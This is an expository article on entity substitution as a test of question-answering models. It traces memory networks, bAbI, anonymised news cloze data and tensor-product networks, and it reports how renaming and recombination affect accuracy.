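# Entity substitution as a test of question-answering models

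## What changing a name in a question can show

Entity substitution tests question-answering models, which answer questions about a given text. The tester replaces the names of people, places, organisations or objects in the text, and sometimes dates or numbers, then makes the same replacements in the question and the expected answer. The reasoning that leads from the text to the answer stays the same. If a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, its score depended in some way on the names.

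The method is useful because a right answer can come from more than one source. Most current question-answering systems are language models, which are neural networks pretrained on a large general body of text and often fine-tuned, or trained further, on a particular task. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call what the weights retain from training parametric memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with contextual knowledge, the content of the passage that the model receives with the question. If a model receives an article about Paris along with a question about the capital of France, the answer "Paris" could come from either source.

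### A story and its twin

The method is easiest to see in generated stories, because a person can check every step. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that a simulation writes out as short stories. The characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four people, six locations and three objects. Most answers are a single word, so they can be marked right or wrong.

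Here is a story in that style, next to a copy with "kitchen" changed to "cafe". The swap comes from Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), who replaced all six bAbI locations in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Mary took the football. | Mary took the football. |
| Sentence 2 | John went to the garden. | John went to the garden. |
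| Sentence 3 | Mary went to the kitchen. | Mary went to the cafe. |
| Question | Where is the football? | Where is the football? |
| Answer | kitchen | cafe |

The football's location has to be inferred from two sentences. Sentence 1 links the football to Mary, and sentence 3 gives her latest location. Nothing after sentence 1 takes the football away from her, so it is wherever she is. Researchers call each such step from one fact to the next a hop, which makes this a two-hop question. Sentences 1 and 3 are its supporting facts, the sentences on which the correct answer depends, and sentence 2 is a distraction.

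When run on the renamed story, the same procedure goes through the same sentences in the same order, and only the word at the end differs. It never uses any fact about kitchens.

Weston and colleagues took the idea to an extreme by shuffling the letters of the alphabet, so that "John is in the playground" becomes "Sbdm ip im vdu yonrckblms". They call the resulting dataset equivalent to the original, which is true for a model that has no prior training and learns from the shuffled text. Entity substitution is usually a harder test because the model is trained on the old names and sees the new ones only when it is tested.

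### The renaming formula

Let p be a one-to-one renaming: each name gets exactly one replacement, and no two names get the same one. In the example, p exchanges "kitchen" and "cafe" and leaves every other word alone. Let f be the model. If f uses only the relations in the text, then

f(p(story), p(question)) = p(f(story, question))

On the right-hand side, the model answers the original story with "kitchen", and p changes that to "cafe". On the left-hand side, the model receives the renamed story and should answer "cafe" directly. Renaming before the model answers should give the same result as renaming afterward.

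Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, state the same condition for logic and programming, where two expressions are "alpha-equivalent" if they differ only in the names of their variables. For example, a function that adds one to x is the same as one that adds one to y. Işık and Li divide the vocabulary into interchangeable symbols, which a renaming may permute, and symbols with a fixed identity, which it must leave unchanged. In the football story, the people, places and objects are interchangeable, while "took", "went" and "where" are fixed.

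For simple facts made of two entities and a relation, *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) explains why such a condition should hold. Negating a fact or reading it in reverse changes only the relation, while renaming changes only the entities, so renaming commutes with either operation, meaning that their order does not matter. For example, "the office is north of the bedroom" reverses to "the bedroom is south of the office". Replacing "office" with "library" before or after the reversal gives the same sentence, "the bedroom is south of the library".

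The mapping p has to be one-to-one. If it mapped both "kitchen" and "garden" to "cafe", Mary and John would be in the same place, and a question about who is in the kitchen would have two correct answers instead of one.

Entity substitution also assumes that names are interchangeable, which can be false. In bAbI's task on motives, hungry people go to the kitchen, and a question may ask where a hungry Daniel will go. If nothing in the story connects hunger with a particular room, the model has to answer from a rule learned in training. Replacing "kitchen" with "attic" removes the link to hunger that the question depends on, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence of a fault.

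Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as comparing a program's outputs on related inputs. Correct outputs must satisfy a specified relation, so a violation exposes a fault even when nobody knows the right output. The paper gives the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, where changing "good" to "excellent" should leave the label unchanged. In entity substitution, the output has to change to match the new input.

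A model can satisfy the formula and still be wrong. If it answers "garden" to both versions of the football story, it has obeyed the formula exactly and made two mistakes. The same gap appears in a score that Işık and Li use, called alpha-covariance. The tester makes n renamed versions of one problem, undoes the renaming in each of the model's answers, and counts the distinct answers that remain. With u distinct answers, the score is

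1 − (u − 1) / (n − 1)

Suppose five versions of the football story yield "kitchen" four times and "garden" once, after the renaming is undone. Then u is 2 and the score is 0.75. If all five answers were "garden", the score would be 1. The score measures only consistency, so a tester interested in correctness also has to check the answers.

### Three failures under one score

A model could answer the kitchen story correctly and the cafe story wrongly for at least three reasons.

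The model may choose the wrong fact. For example, it answers "garden" because it used John's sentence instead of Mary's. The new word could well be the cause, if an unfamiliar word makes a sentence harder for the network to match to the question.

The model may find the right fact, sentence 3, but still output the old word, "kitchen". A system that picks its answer from a list of words fixed during training is prone to this error. If "cafe" is not on the list, the system cannot output it, even if it tracks Mary and the football perfectly.

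Or the model may answer from memory instead of from the text. It outputs "kitchen" again, but this time without using sentence 3. If the football ended up in the kitchen in most of the training stories, the word "football" alone could be enough to produce the answer. Passages about the real world provide far more opportunities for this. Longpre and colleagues illustrate it with a passage about the United States entering the First World War, in which they replace Germany with Taiwan. If a model is asked whom the United States fought and answers "Germany", the answer is historically correct and counts as a failure only because the task was to answer from the passage.

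In the cafe story, a model that has trouble producing new words and a model that relies on a remembered link between footballs and kitchens both answer "kitchen". Changing the cafe to a bathroom, a place the model has often given as an answer before, distinguishes the two causes. A model that only has trouble producing new words will now answer "bathroom", while one that relies on the remembered link will still answer "kitchen".

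Plain accuracy, the share of answers that are right, scores all of these errors as zero. Three models could each score 70% on a set of renamed stories and make entirely different kinds of errors on the other 30%. They would also need different fixes, since a larger output vocabulary does not help a model that loses track of Mary.

Sorting wrong answers by type shows some of what an accuracy score leaves out. Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that a model answered correctly before the swap, then sort its new answers into original, substitute and other. For the cafe story, these would be "kitchen", "cafe" and anything else, such as "garden". This separates out many of the wrong-fact errors, but it still groups the old word and the remembered answer together. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, sort errors by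 whether the answer overlaps with the correct one. Their models answer by marking a stretch of the passage. An answer that shares no word with the correct one counts as a wrong entity, while one that partly matches it, such as "Mary" where the passage has "Mary Smith", counts as a wrong boundary. A wrong boundary is a much smaller fault, because the model has found the right person but marked the name badly.

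### How new is a new name?

"Unseen" can mean several things, and a test result is hard to interpret until the tester has settled which.

The mildest case is a name that occurs in the training data, but never in the role it has in the test. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a dataset built around such gaps, in which the task is to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", while in the test it also appears as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The equivalent in the football story would be if "cafe" appeared in many training stories but never as the answer, so that the model had practice in reading the word but not in producing it.

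A bigger step is to use a name that is absent from fine-tuning but familiar from pretraining. "Cafe" is such a name for a pretrained model fine-tuned on bAbI. The six bAbI locations are the office, garden, hallway, bathroom, bedroom and kitchen, so no fine-tuning story contains a cafe. The pretraining text will have contained many sentences about people going to cafes, so the model does not have to work out from one story that a cafe is a place. The test can show whether fine-tuning tied the skill of tracking objects to those six words.

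Pretraining also complicates the hedgehog test. Kim and Linzen trained their models only on COGS, so they controlled every sentence in the training data. A model pretrained on a large part of the web has surely been trained on many sentences in which "hedgehog" is the object of a verb. For such a model, researchers can claim at most that the fine-tuning data never uses the word in that role.

The most extreme substitution is an invented name, as in "Mary went to the zorvat", which has no associations from pretraining that could help or mislead the model. Yan and colleagues use a similar range of substitutes for people's names: the answer to another test question ("Michael"), a name from an outside list of real names ("Ashvith"), or a random string of the same length as the original ("Uqlcs"). Even the random string is not wholly new to a modern language model, which breaks unfamiliar words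 into shorter pieces that appeared in its training data.

A tester who wants a symbol the model has never seen has to add a new entry to the model's vocabulary. Işık and Li explain why such a symbol is so hard for a standard network to handle. The network represents each vocabulary entry by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, so it has no learned embedding for a new symbol. The embeddings must differ for the network to tell symbols apart, but the more its processing depends on those differences, the less of it carries over to a symbol whose numbers are new.

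An invented word makes the strictest test because it removes the influence of pretraining, but its oddness may partly explain a low score on zorvats. "Cafe" reads naturally, though pretraining can still influence the answer. Testers need invented words to exclude recall, but they will learn more from plausible names about how a model copes with new people and companies.

### What a pass leaves open

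A model must obey the formula to count as answering from the relations in the text. This requirement covers every step from reading the text to printing the answer, so a model can track Mary and the football correctly and still break the formula at the last step. Obeying the formula does not prove that a model answers from those relations, as the football story shows.

The rule "give the last place mentioned" yields "kitchen" on the original story and "cafe" on the renamed one, both correct. It satisfies the formula under every renaming of places, because renaming the last place doesn't change its position in the story. The rule ignores the football, the question and Mary. It is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on data like the training data without the reasoning the task's designers intended.

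Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a visual case with the same structure. A network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and are larger than the moons. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position fit these pictures equally well. Randomising the sizes defeats the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule. Each change to the test defeats only the rules that depend on the changed feature. Renaming therefore defeats rules that depend on particular names, but not a rule like the one Geirhos and colleagues report for the language model BERT, which beat chance at choosing between arguments by detecting the word "not".

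They advise crediting a model with a high-level ability only when no shortcut explains the result equally well. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasoning from memorization and from comprehension, both of which can also produce correct answers. Changing a name mainly tests for memorization, which, as the paper defines it, typically keeps working only when changes in wording are small.

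Handling a new name may take little skill. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that putting a new noun into a known sentence pattern requires only filling a fixed slot. The harder items in COGS change the pattern. Training sentences nest at most two prepositional phrases, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table", while test sentences nest between three and twelve. A model that fills slots perfectly could still fail on all of these longer sentences.

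The tester has to change the story's structure to catch a model that uses the last-place rule. One of the sample stories from Weston and colleagues already has a suitable structure. John picks up the football in the playground, and then Bob goes to the kitchen. The last place mentioned is the kitchen, but the football is in the playground. The Mary story would also work if John's trip to the garden came last.

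A better rule would be to find whoever took the football and give the last place that person went, which would still work after that change. This rule is close to the intended reasoning, and the two will give the same answer however the three sentences about Mary and John are renamed or reordered, as long as Mary still takes the football before she leaves for the kitchen. Telling them apart requires a new event, such as Mary dropping the football in the hallway on her way to the kitchen, in which case the rule wrongly answers "kitchen."

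## Models that could not answer with a new word, 2014 to 2019

Between 2014 and 2019, many of the neural networks that answered questions about stories chose each answer from a fixed list of words, so they could not produce a new name such as "cafe". A low score on questions with new names can therefore be very weak evidence about how well a model from this period reasoned.

### How a memory network chose its answer

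*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2015; preprint 2014) described an early design of this kind. A memory network stores each sentence of a story in its own slot. It scores every stored sentence against the question and selects the best match, then scores the sentences again against both the question and the selected sentence to find a second. Finally, it scores every word in its dictionary against the question and the two selected sentences, and outputs the highest-scoring word. In the football story, the question leads to "Mary took the football" because both contain "football". The name "Mary" in that sentence leads to "Mary went to the kitchen", and "kitchen" should then score highest.

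Every score compares two vectors, which are lists of numbers. The network learns a vector for each word in its dictionary and adds the vectors of the words in a sentence to get a vector for the sentence. The training data marked the supporting facts, so the network learned directly which sentences to select. On simulated stories with four characters, three objects and five rooms, it answered 99.9% of the hardest questions correctly. An LSTM, a standard network of the time that read the text word by word, answered 29.0% correctly.

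Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need to mark supporting facts. Their network doesn't select one sentence outright. It gives every sentence a weight and blends them:

pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ)

o = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

answer probabilities = softmax(W(o + u))

Here u is the question's vector, and each sentence i has two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for the blend. Softmax turns a set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For another hop, the network adds o to u and repeats the first two lines. The table W holds one row of output weights for each word in the dictionary, or 177 rows for bAbI.

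Suppose this network was trained on stories that never mention a cafe and then receives "Mary went to the cafe". It has no vector for "cafe", so the sentence's vector is the sum of the vectors for "Mary", "went", "to" and "the", plus, at best, a stand-in for the last word. The network may still give this sentence the most weight, because "Mary" is enough to connect it with the football. But the blend it passes on contains no information about where she went. "Mary went to the attic" would produce the same numbers if "attic" were also new.

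The last line fails for a separate reason. W has no row for "cafe", so softmax divides all of the probability among the 177 words it does have. The model must answer with one of those words, and a familiar place such as "kitchen" is a likely choice.

Adding a blank entry for "cafe" would not help much, since its vector and its row in W would hold arbitrary starting values. Even a word that appears in many training stories has a problem if it is never the answer. In a network that keeps its output weights separate from its word vectors, each training example changes a word's row in W in proportion to

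(y − p)(o + u)

where p is the probability that the network gave the word, and y is 1 if the word was the right answer and 0 if it was not. For a word that is never the answer, y is always 0. Every example then pushes the row away from the vectors that questions produce, so training teaches the network to avoid the word.

### A test with Bilbo and Frodo

Weston and colleagues anticipated that a model would encounter words it had not been trained on. They noted that even a well-read person has to deal with "Boromir" the first time the name appears in *The Lord of the Rings*. They described an unknown word by its neighbours. For each word, the network keeps one record of the words that have occurred to its left and another of those to its right. "Mount-Doom" in "Frodo journeyed to Mount-Doom" then resembles the other words that follow "journeyed to", which are places. During training, they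 treated some known words as unknown so that the network had to use the neighbours instead.

Neighbouring words indicate what kind of thing a word names, but they are a poor guide to which one, because the Shire and the Grey-havens both follow "to the". The researchers therefore added features that record whether the same word occurs in both of the texts being compared. These exact matches are useful for known words too, since short learned vectors tend to make words with similar uses hard to tell apart.

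The network was trained on the simulated stories and then tested on one about Bilbo, Frodo and the ring, which used familiar verbs but new names. In the story, Frodo takes the ring to Mount-Doom, drops it there and returns to the Shire, after which Bilbo travels to the Grey-havens. The network correctly identified where the ring, Bilbo and Frodo ended up. Without the extra features for unseen words, it failed completely.

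The test has only one story and three questions, but a correct answer about the ring rules out two simple strategies. A network that gave the last place mentioned would put the ring in the Grey-havens, and one that followed the last person to take it would put it in the Shire. A network could still answer correctly by giving the last place named before the ring's final mention. The comparison with and without the features is more informative, because it shows that the same trained skill could fail or succeed depending on how the network represented a new word.

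Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016), in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They generated conversations about booking a restaurant and kept half of the cuisines and locations out of the training conversations. At each turn, a memory network had to choose the right reply from a list. The list included replies with the withheld names, so the network could not fail because the right reply was missing.

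On the task of turning a customer's request into a database query, the network chose 99.9% of replies correctly with familiar names and 72.3% with new ones. The share of conversations without a mistake fell from 99.6% to zero. The replies it still chose correctly were those that did not depend on the new words.

The fix again combined type matching with exact matching. If a word in a candidate reply also appeared in the conversation, and the restaurant database listed it as a cuisine, the researchers added a "cuisine" label to that reply. This raised accuracy with new names to 96.5% of replies and 82.7% of whole conversations. The method works only if the new names and their types are already in a database.

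### News stories without names

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, had the opposite worry, that a network might have learned too much about a name. They built more than a million fill-in-the-blank, or "cloze", questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles by deleting one entity at a time from the bullet-point summaries. Some of these questions can be answered without reading the article. For example, a system that has learned which words often go together in the Daily Mail will complete a headline about beating "breast X" with "cancer".

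To block this, they used software to find every mention of each entity in an article and replaced it with a numbered marker. The presenter Jeremy Clarkson became "ent212", and the producer he allegedly struck became "ent193". They reshuffled the numbers every time the network received an example, so nothing it learned about ent193 in one article could help in the next.

They kept renaming the entities at random during training, so tying an answer to a particular name did not help the network. The markers also solved the output problem because there were few enough of them for a network to train output weights for each one. Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, count roughly 550 in the CNN data. But this meant the network saw familiar markers at test time, so its score does not show how it would handle a new name.

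The best networks of Hermann and colleagues scored 63.8% on CNN and 69.0% on the Daily Mail, compared with 33.2% and 25.5% for always choosing the article's most frequent entity. Hermann and colleagues concluded that their data measured reading comprehension, since the article was the only remaining source of answers.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, examined 100 of the CNN questions by hand. Only two required information from more than one sentence. In 54, the answer was in a sentence that repeated or paraphrased the question. Hiding the names had kept networks from answering from memory, but they could still do well by matching the wording around the blank.

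Another 25 of the 100 were close to unanswerable. In eight, the software had linked mentions wrongly, and the other 17 were ambiguous or very hard even for people. Hermann and colleagues give an example of each problem. Their software treated "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" as two people. In a question about where militants raided a village, a reader who sees markers instead of names cannot tell whether the answer should be the region or the country.

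Markers can also make a task easier, which complicates comparisons with real names. Wang and colleagues trained the Stanford Reader, Chen and colleagues' network, on a different set of news questions. It scored 45.8% with real names and 64.5% with markers. They suggest that markers helped because they left the network fewer output weights to learn, carried no distracting meaning, and showed where each candidate answer occurred. A variant achieved nearly the same gain without hiding the names. It labelled the positions of up to five candidates, chose among those labels, and scored 64.4%.

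### Pointing to a word, and the 2019 study

In *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016), Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues dropped the output list. Their network gives each position in the text a weight, adds up the weights at the positions where each candidate word occurs, and answers with the word that has the highest total. To answer "cafe", it only has to put enough weight on where "cafe" appears in the text.

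Pointing also avoids an error that blending can cause. If a text reports a UFO sighting in January and another in March, a network that blends the two months may produce a result closest to "February". A pointing network chooses one of the months in the text. However, it can only give answers that appear in the text, so it cannot answer many counting and yes-or-no questions.

Šuster, Sushil and Daelemans (2019), in *Why can't memory networks read effectively?*, tested how much these choices mattered. They used a basic memory network that stored a short window of words around each candidate answer, and ran it on two datasets. CliCR has about 100,000 cloze questions on medical case reports, and they removed those whose answer was not in the report. In the Children's Book Test, a network reads 20 sentences of a story and fills a gap in the next sentence.

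On CliCR, around 60% of the answers in the development set never appeared as answers in the training set. The network's output layer had to cover about 567,000 entities. The network's F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, was 16.8 out of 100. Always choosing the most frequent entity in the case report scored higher, at 19.0.

| Version of the memory network | F1 on CliCR |
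|---|---|
| Basic network | 16.8 |
| Basic network, only answers that occur in the training data | 25.0 |
| Numbered markers instead of names | 18.1 |
| Pointing to the best-matching window | 34.7 |
| Numbered markers and a flag for the best-matching window | 33.9 |

Pointing doubled the score, but it both removes the need for output weights for each entity and stops the network from blending the windows. The versions with markers help to separate these effects. Markers cut the output list to 443 entries, almost all of which occurred in training, but added only 1.3 points. Flagging the best-matching window then added almost 16 more. Without the flag, the network trained on markers gave its best-matching window an average weight of 0.016 out of 1, so its blend was probably close to a plain average of the whole report.

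The output list did matter. The Stanford Reader also has output weights tied to entities, but it reads the text with a stronger network, and its score on CliCR rose from 15.8 with names to 41.3 with markers. Some of that gain may come from the other benefits of markers that Wang and colleagues describe, but the difference probably arises because a better output list is of little use to a network that has already lost the relevant window in the blend.

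New names accounted for only part of the memory networks' poor results. The best repaired memory network scored 38.7, while a simple baseline that chose the candidate whose surrounding text most resembled the question scored 43.7. BiDAF, a more elaborate network that points to its answer, scored 52.8.

On the Children's Book Test, a memory network predicted missing names with 44.5% accuracy overall and 57.1% when the answer had occurred in training. For common nouns, most of which had occurred in training, the same restriction raised accuracy only from 48.2% to 49.0%. A network given the question without the story scored 43.1% on names, almost as much as the memory network, and 53.3% when the answer had occurred in training. Much of the memory network's loss on new names therefore came from the absence of learned links between questions and answers, which do not depend on reading the story.

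Šuster and colleagues recommend that testers control for unseen answers when they report results. They also caution that they studied one basic design on two cloze datasets, and that vectors from pretrained language models might do better.

### From whole words to pieces

By then, many researchers treated new names as a problem of representation. They commonly gave all rare and unknown words the same vector, so a model could not tell two new names apart. Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Word Embeddings for Reading Comprehension*, found that giving each unknown word its own random vector worked better on the names in the Children's Book Test, where about 20% of test answers were absent from training. A random vector has no meaning, but it lets a network recognise the same name in the question and the story. Other researchers tried to supply some meaning by building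 a vector from a word's spelling or, as in *Learning to Compute Word Embeddings On the Fly* (2017), from its dictionary definition.

Ebrahimi, Sarker and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Capability of Memory Networks for Reasoning*, considered neither such remedies nor pointing sufficient for carrying reasoning over to a new subject. Their memory network answered only yes or no to whether a statement followed from a collection of facts, so it never had to produce a new word. They randomly mapped the names in every collection to one shared set of symbols, much as Hermann and colleagues had done with news. On new collections of real-world facts, accuracy was 96% with this renaming and 43% without it. On artificial problems that needed long chains of inference, it was 52% with renaming and 48% without. Renaming let the network apply what it had learned to new names, but did not give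 it the ability to follow long chains of inference.

Pretrained language models changed how unfamiliar words were processed. Most of these models split such a word into shorter pieces, or subwords, so "zorvat" might become "zor" and "vat", both of which have trained vectors. A model that generates text can also write the word one piece at a time, using output weights trained on other words, while a model that marks its answer in the passage needs no output weights for the word.

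A new name can still be harder to read or write than a common one, and the pieces it is split into carry associations from other words. But a pretrained model that answers "kitchen" to the cafe story can produce the word "cafe", so its mistake must have another cause.

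## Shortcuts behind high scores on synthetic reasoning tests, 2015 to 2024

A network that can read and write every word in a test may still get its right answers from patterns in the data. The bAbI stories gave networks ample opportunity to do this, because one program generated both the training and test stories, with the same people, places and events.

### How the bAbI program writes a story

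The program works like a text adventure game. It keeps a record of a small world, including where each person is, what they are holding and whether they are hungry. Characters act through commands such as "go", "get", "drop" and "give", and rules block impossible actions, such as dropping something the character does not have. A simple grammar turns each command into a sentence and picks among synonyms, so "get" may become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". Because the record is always up to date, the program can compute the answer to any question it generates.

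Each of the 20 tasks uses only some of the commands. Questions about where a person is require only "go", while questions about where the football is also require "get" and "drop". Weston and colleagues generated 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions for each task, and counted 95% accuracy as a pass, a threshold they call arbitrary.

Four people and six locations allow only 24 facts of the form "Mary is in the kitchen", and nearly all of them will appear in 1,000 training questions. The test questions arrange these facts into new stories but introduce no new names or kinds of event. A network can therefore score 100% on a task without ever applying a skill to a name that was not in its training data.

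### Solving all 20 tasks

The original memory network averaged 75% across the tasks, and an extended version reached 93%. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) then described the first network to pass all 20.

Their network does not store every sentence. It has a fixed set of memory cells, usually between 5 and 20, and updates them as it reads. Each cell has a key w, which stays fixed while the network reads a story, and a content h, which changes. For a sentence with vector s, a gate decides how much to change the cell:

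g = σ(s · h + s · w)

Here σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1. The gate opens when the sentence matches either the cell's key or its current content. Suppose one cell has a key for Mary and another has a key for the ball. "Mary picked up the ball" opens both gates, and the ball's cell now records that Mary has it. "Mary went to the garden" should then open the ball's gate too, because the cell's content involves Mary, so the network can update the ball's location from a sentence that doesn't mention the ball.

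With 10,000 training questions per task, the mean error was 0.5%, and the error on the worst task was 4.1%. These are the best results from repeated runs, with a separate network trained for each task. *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports that a single network of this kind, trained on all the tasks together, had a mean error of 9.7% and failed about five of them.

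Some researchers had doubted from the start that a high score would mean much. Lee, He and colleagues (2015) argued in *Reasoning in Vector Space* that bAbI requires several steps of reasoning but "only minimal semantic understanding". They pointed out that the questions about people and objects in rooms can all be reduced to one relation, in which something belongs to a container. For example, if a football belongs to Mary and Mary belongs to the garden, the football belongs to the garden.

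They showed how little machinery this takes by translating each sentence into a relation and doing the rest with algebra. Let f, m and g be vectors of length 1 for the football, Mary and the garden. The table of numbers fmᵀ, which multiplies every number in f by every number in m, stores the fact that Mary has the football, and mgᵀ stores her location. Multiplying the two gives

(fmᵀ)(mgᵀ) = f(mᵀm)gᵀ = fgᵀ

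because mᵀm is 1. The result is the table for "the football is in the garden". With a few more operations of this sort, they reached near-perfect accuracy on all 20 tasks. The algebra works for any names whose vectors are easy to tell apart, so it would pass a renaming test automatically. The trained networks offered no such guarantee, and their accuracy on bAbI could not reveal whether they had found anything similar.

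### Tired people go to the bedroom

Task 20, on people's motives, is the clearest example of how a learned pair of words can replace reasoning. In both the training and test stories, hungry people go to the kitchen, tired people go to the bedroom and bored people go to the garden. A network that has memorised these pairs can answer "Where will Daniel go?" from the word "tired" alone.

The simplest system that Weston and colleagues tested collects words and short phrases from the sentences that share a word with the question, then feeds them to a linear classifier, which adds up a learned weight for each one. It cannot chain facts, and it got only 2% right on the task with two supporting facts, but it scored 76% on task 20, its best result on any task. The LSTM scored 20% on the task with two supporting facts and 91% on task 20.

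Weston and colleagues intended networks to learn common sense from the training data, so a network that learns to pair tired people with the bedroom and bored people with the garden is not cheating. But a renaming test is a poor way to assess its use of these pairs. Swapping "bedroom" and "garden" throughout the test would make a network that relies on them fail almost every question about tired or bored people, while changing Daniel's name to "Julie" would not affect it.

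### Familiar names in unfamiliar tasks

Most of the other tasks do not depend on what a particular name means, so a tester can fairly ask whether a skill learned with one person carries over to another. Schlag and Schmidhuber give the example of a network trained on stories in which Daniel picks things up but Mary only walks between rooms. If Mary picks up the milk in a test story, the network should still be able to answer a question about what she is carrying.

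They built a network, TPR-RNN, that was meant to make this easy. It is based on the tensor product representation, a method of storing structures as products of vectors. The method separates roles, which are slots such as "the place where someone is", from fillers, which are the things that occupy them. Lee and colleagues had assigned these by hand, while TPR-RNN learns to extract them. It splits "Mary went to the kitchen" into three vectors, for Mary, for the relation "is at" and for the kitchen, and adds their product to a memory F:

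F ← F − (Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ old place) + (Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen)

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the next. The subtraction removes Mary's previous location. To answer "Where is Mary?", the network multiplies F by its vectors for Mary and "is at", which ideally leaves the vector for the kitchen. It can repeat the lookup up to three times, so it can go from the football to Mary and then to the kitchen.

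This separation should help with new pairings because the multiplication is the same for every name. If the network has learned a vector for Mary from stories about walking and a vector for "is holding" from stories about Daniel, it can store "Mary is holding the milk" without further training. The weak point is the step before the multiplication, where small trained networks have to extract clean vectors from a sentence that pairs a name and an action for the first time.

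To test this, Schlag and Schmidhuber combined eight bAbI tasks that share the same four names and added five new names: Alex, Glenn, Jordan, Mike and Logan. Alex appeared in training stories from all eight tasks, Glenn from six, Jordan from four, Mike from two and Logan from one. The test covered all 40 combinations of new name and task. They report high accuracy on combinations that were missing from training, and better generalisation than an earlier leading network, but they show the scores only in a chart. Their averages may overstate how well the network handled new names, because only 20% of the generated stories had the new name in the question. A network could get all of those questions wrong and still score 80%.

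Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, made a more demanding version called sys-bAbI. The characters are Daniel, John, Sandra and Mary in ten of the bAbI tasks they used, and Bill, Fred, Julie and Mary in two others, on uncertain locations and on the order of events. Park and colleagues trained each network on all 20 tasks, then swapped Daniel, John and Sandra with Bill, Fred and Julie in the test stories for these 12 tasks. Every name had appeared in training, but most now appeared in tasks where the network had not seen them before. The answers to location questions stayed the same, so a network's fixed list of possible answers cannot explain mistakes on those questions.

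| Network | Error with original names | Error with exchanged names |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 3.71% | 8.72% |
| Distributed Associative Memory | 0.48% | 5.25% |
| Self-Attentive Associative Memory | 0.49% | 4.19% |
| TPR-RNN | 0.79% | 8.74% |
| TPR-RNN with the new module | 0.69% | 5.61% |
| Fast Weight Memory | 0.79% | 2.85% |
| Fast Weight Memory with the new module | 0.45% | 1.21% |

These are averages over ten runs. TPR-RNN's error rose elevenfold, the largest increase of the seven, even though its design was supposed to make names interchangeable. Fast Weight Memory, which also uses tensor products but reads word by word, did much better. So keeping roles and fillers apart in memory is not enough if the network fills that memory with poorly separated vectors.

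The exchange increased errors much more on some tasks than on others. TPR-RNN's error rate rose only from 0.05% to 0.30% on yes-or-no questions, but from 1.32% to 20.46% on counting and from 0.66% to 28.65% on the simplest task with pronouns. Three of the four other unmodified networks also had error rates of about 18% to 22% on that pronoun task after the exchange, up from almost zero.

One of the stories that Park and colleagues analysed suggests why. Julie moves to the office, and "afterward she journeyed to the kitchen". Bill then goes to the hallway and on to the kitchen. Asked where Julie is, Fast Weight Memory answered "office". It used the sentence that names Julie and missed the one that refers to her as "she". When Sandra and Daniel replaced Julie and Bill, it linked the sentences correctly. The training tasks that feature Julie probably never connected her with a pronoun, so an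 unfamiliar pairing of familiar words was enough to make the model choose the wrong fact.

The new module in the table improves the splitting step. The words of a sentence, or parts of the network's internal state, compete for roles and fillers, and the network refines the assignment over two or three rounds. The module cut Fast Weight Memory's error on the pronoun task from 8.13% to 0.06%. Adding parameters alone does not explain the gain, since a larger version without the module still had an overall error of 2.16%.

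Changing the training data is another remedy. Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, tested SmolLM2-1.7B, a small pretrained language model, on bAbI stories whose entities appeared nowhere in the bAbI training data. The model scored 54.9% before any bAbI training. They then trained it either on the original 1,000 examples per task, repeated many times, or on a much larger set with new entities. For the same amount of training text, the larger set gave substantially better results. The larger set also had many more distinct stories, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having more names.

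### Known events in new combinations

Exchanging names leaves the plot of every story unchanged. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, instead varied the plots and kept the simple vocabulary. They rewrote the bAbI program so that they could control which events, sentence types and questions appear together. In the original data, one task involves tracking objects and another involves pronouns, but no task needs both. A Dyna-bAbI test story can combine them, so that a network has to work out who "she" is before it can determine where the milk went.

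Researchers trained T5, a pretrained language model, and networks designed for bAbI on the original tasks. They then tested the models on both ordinary bAbI questions and new combinations.

| Network | 7 tasks, original | 7 tasks, recombined | 12 tasks, original | 12 tasks, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Entity Network | 96.8% | 22.2% | 96.2% | 32.0% |
| Self-Attentive Associative Memory | 99.4% | 26.7% | 99.3% | 35.7% |
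| T5 | 99.8% | 62.7% | 99.5% | 67.4% |

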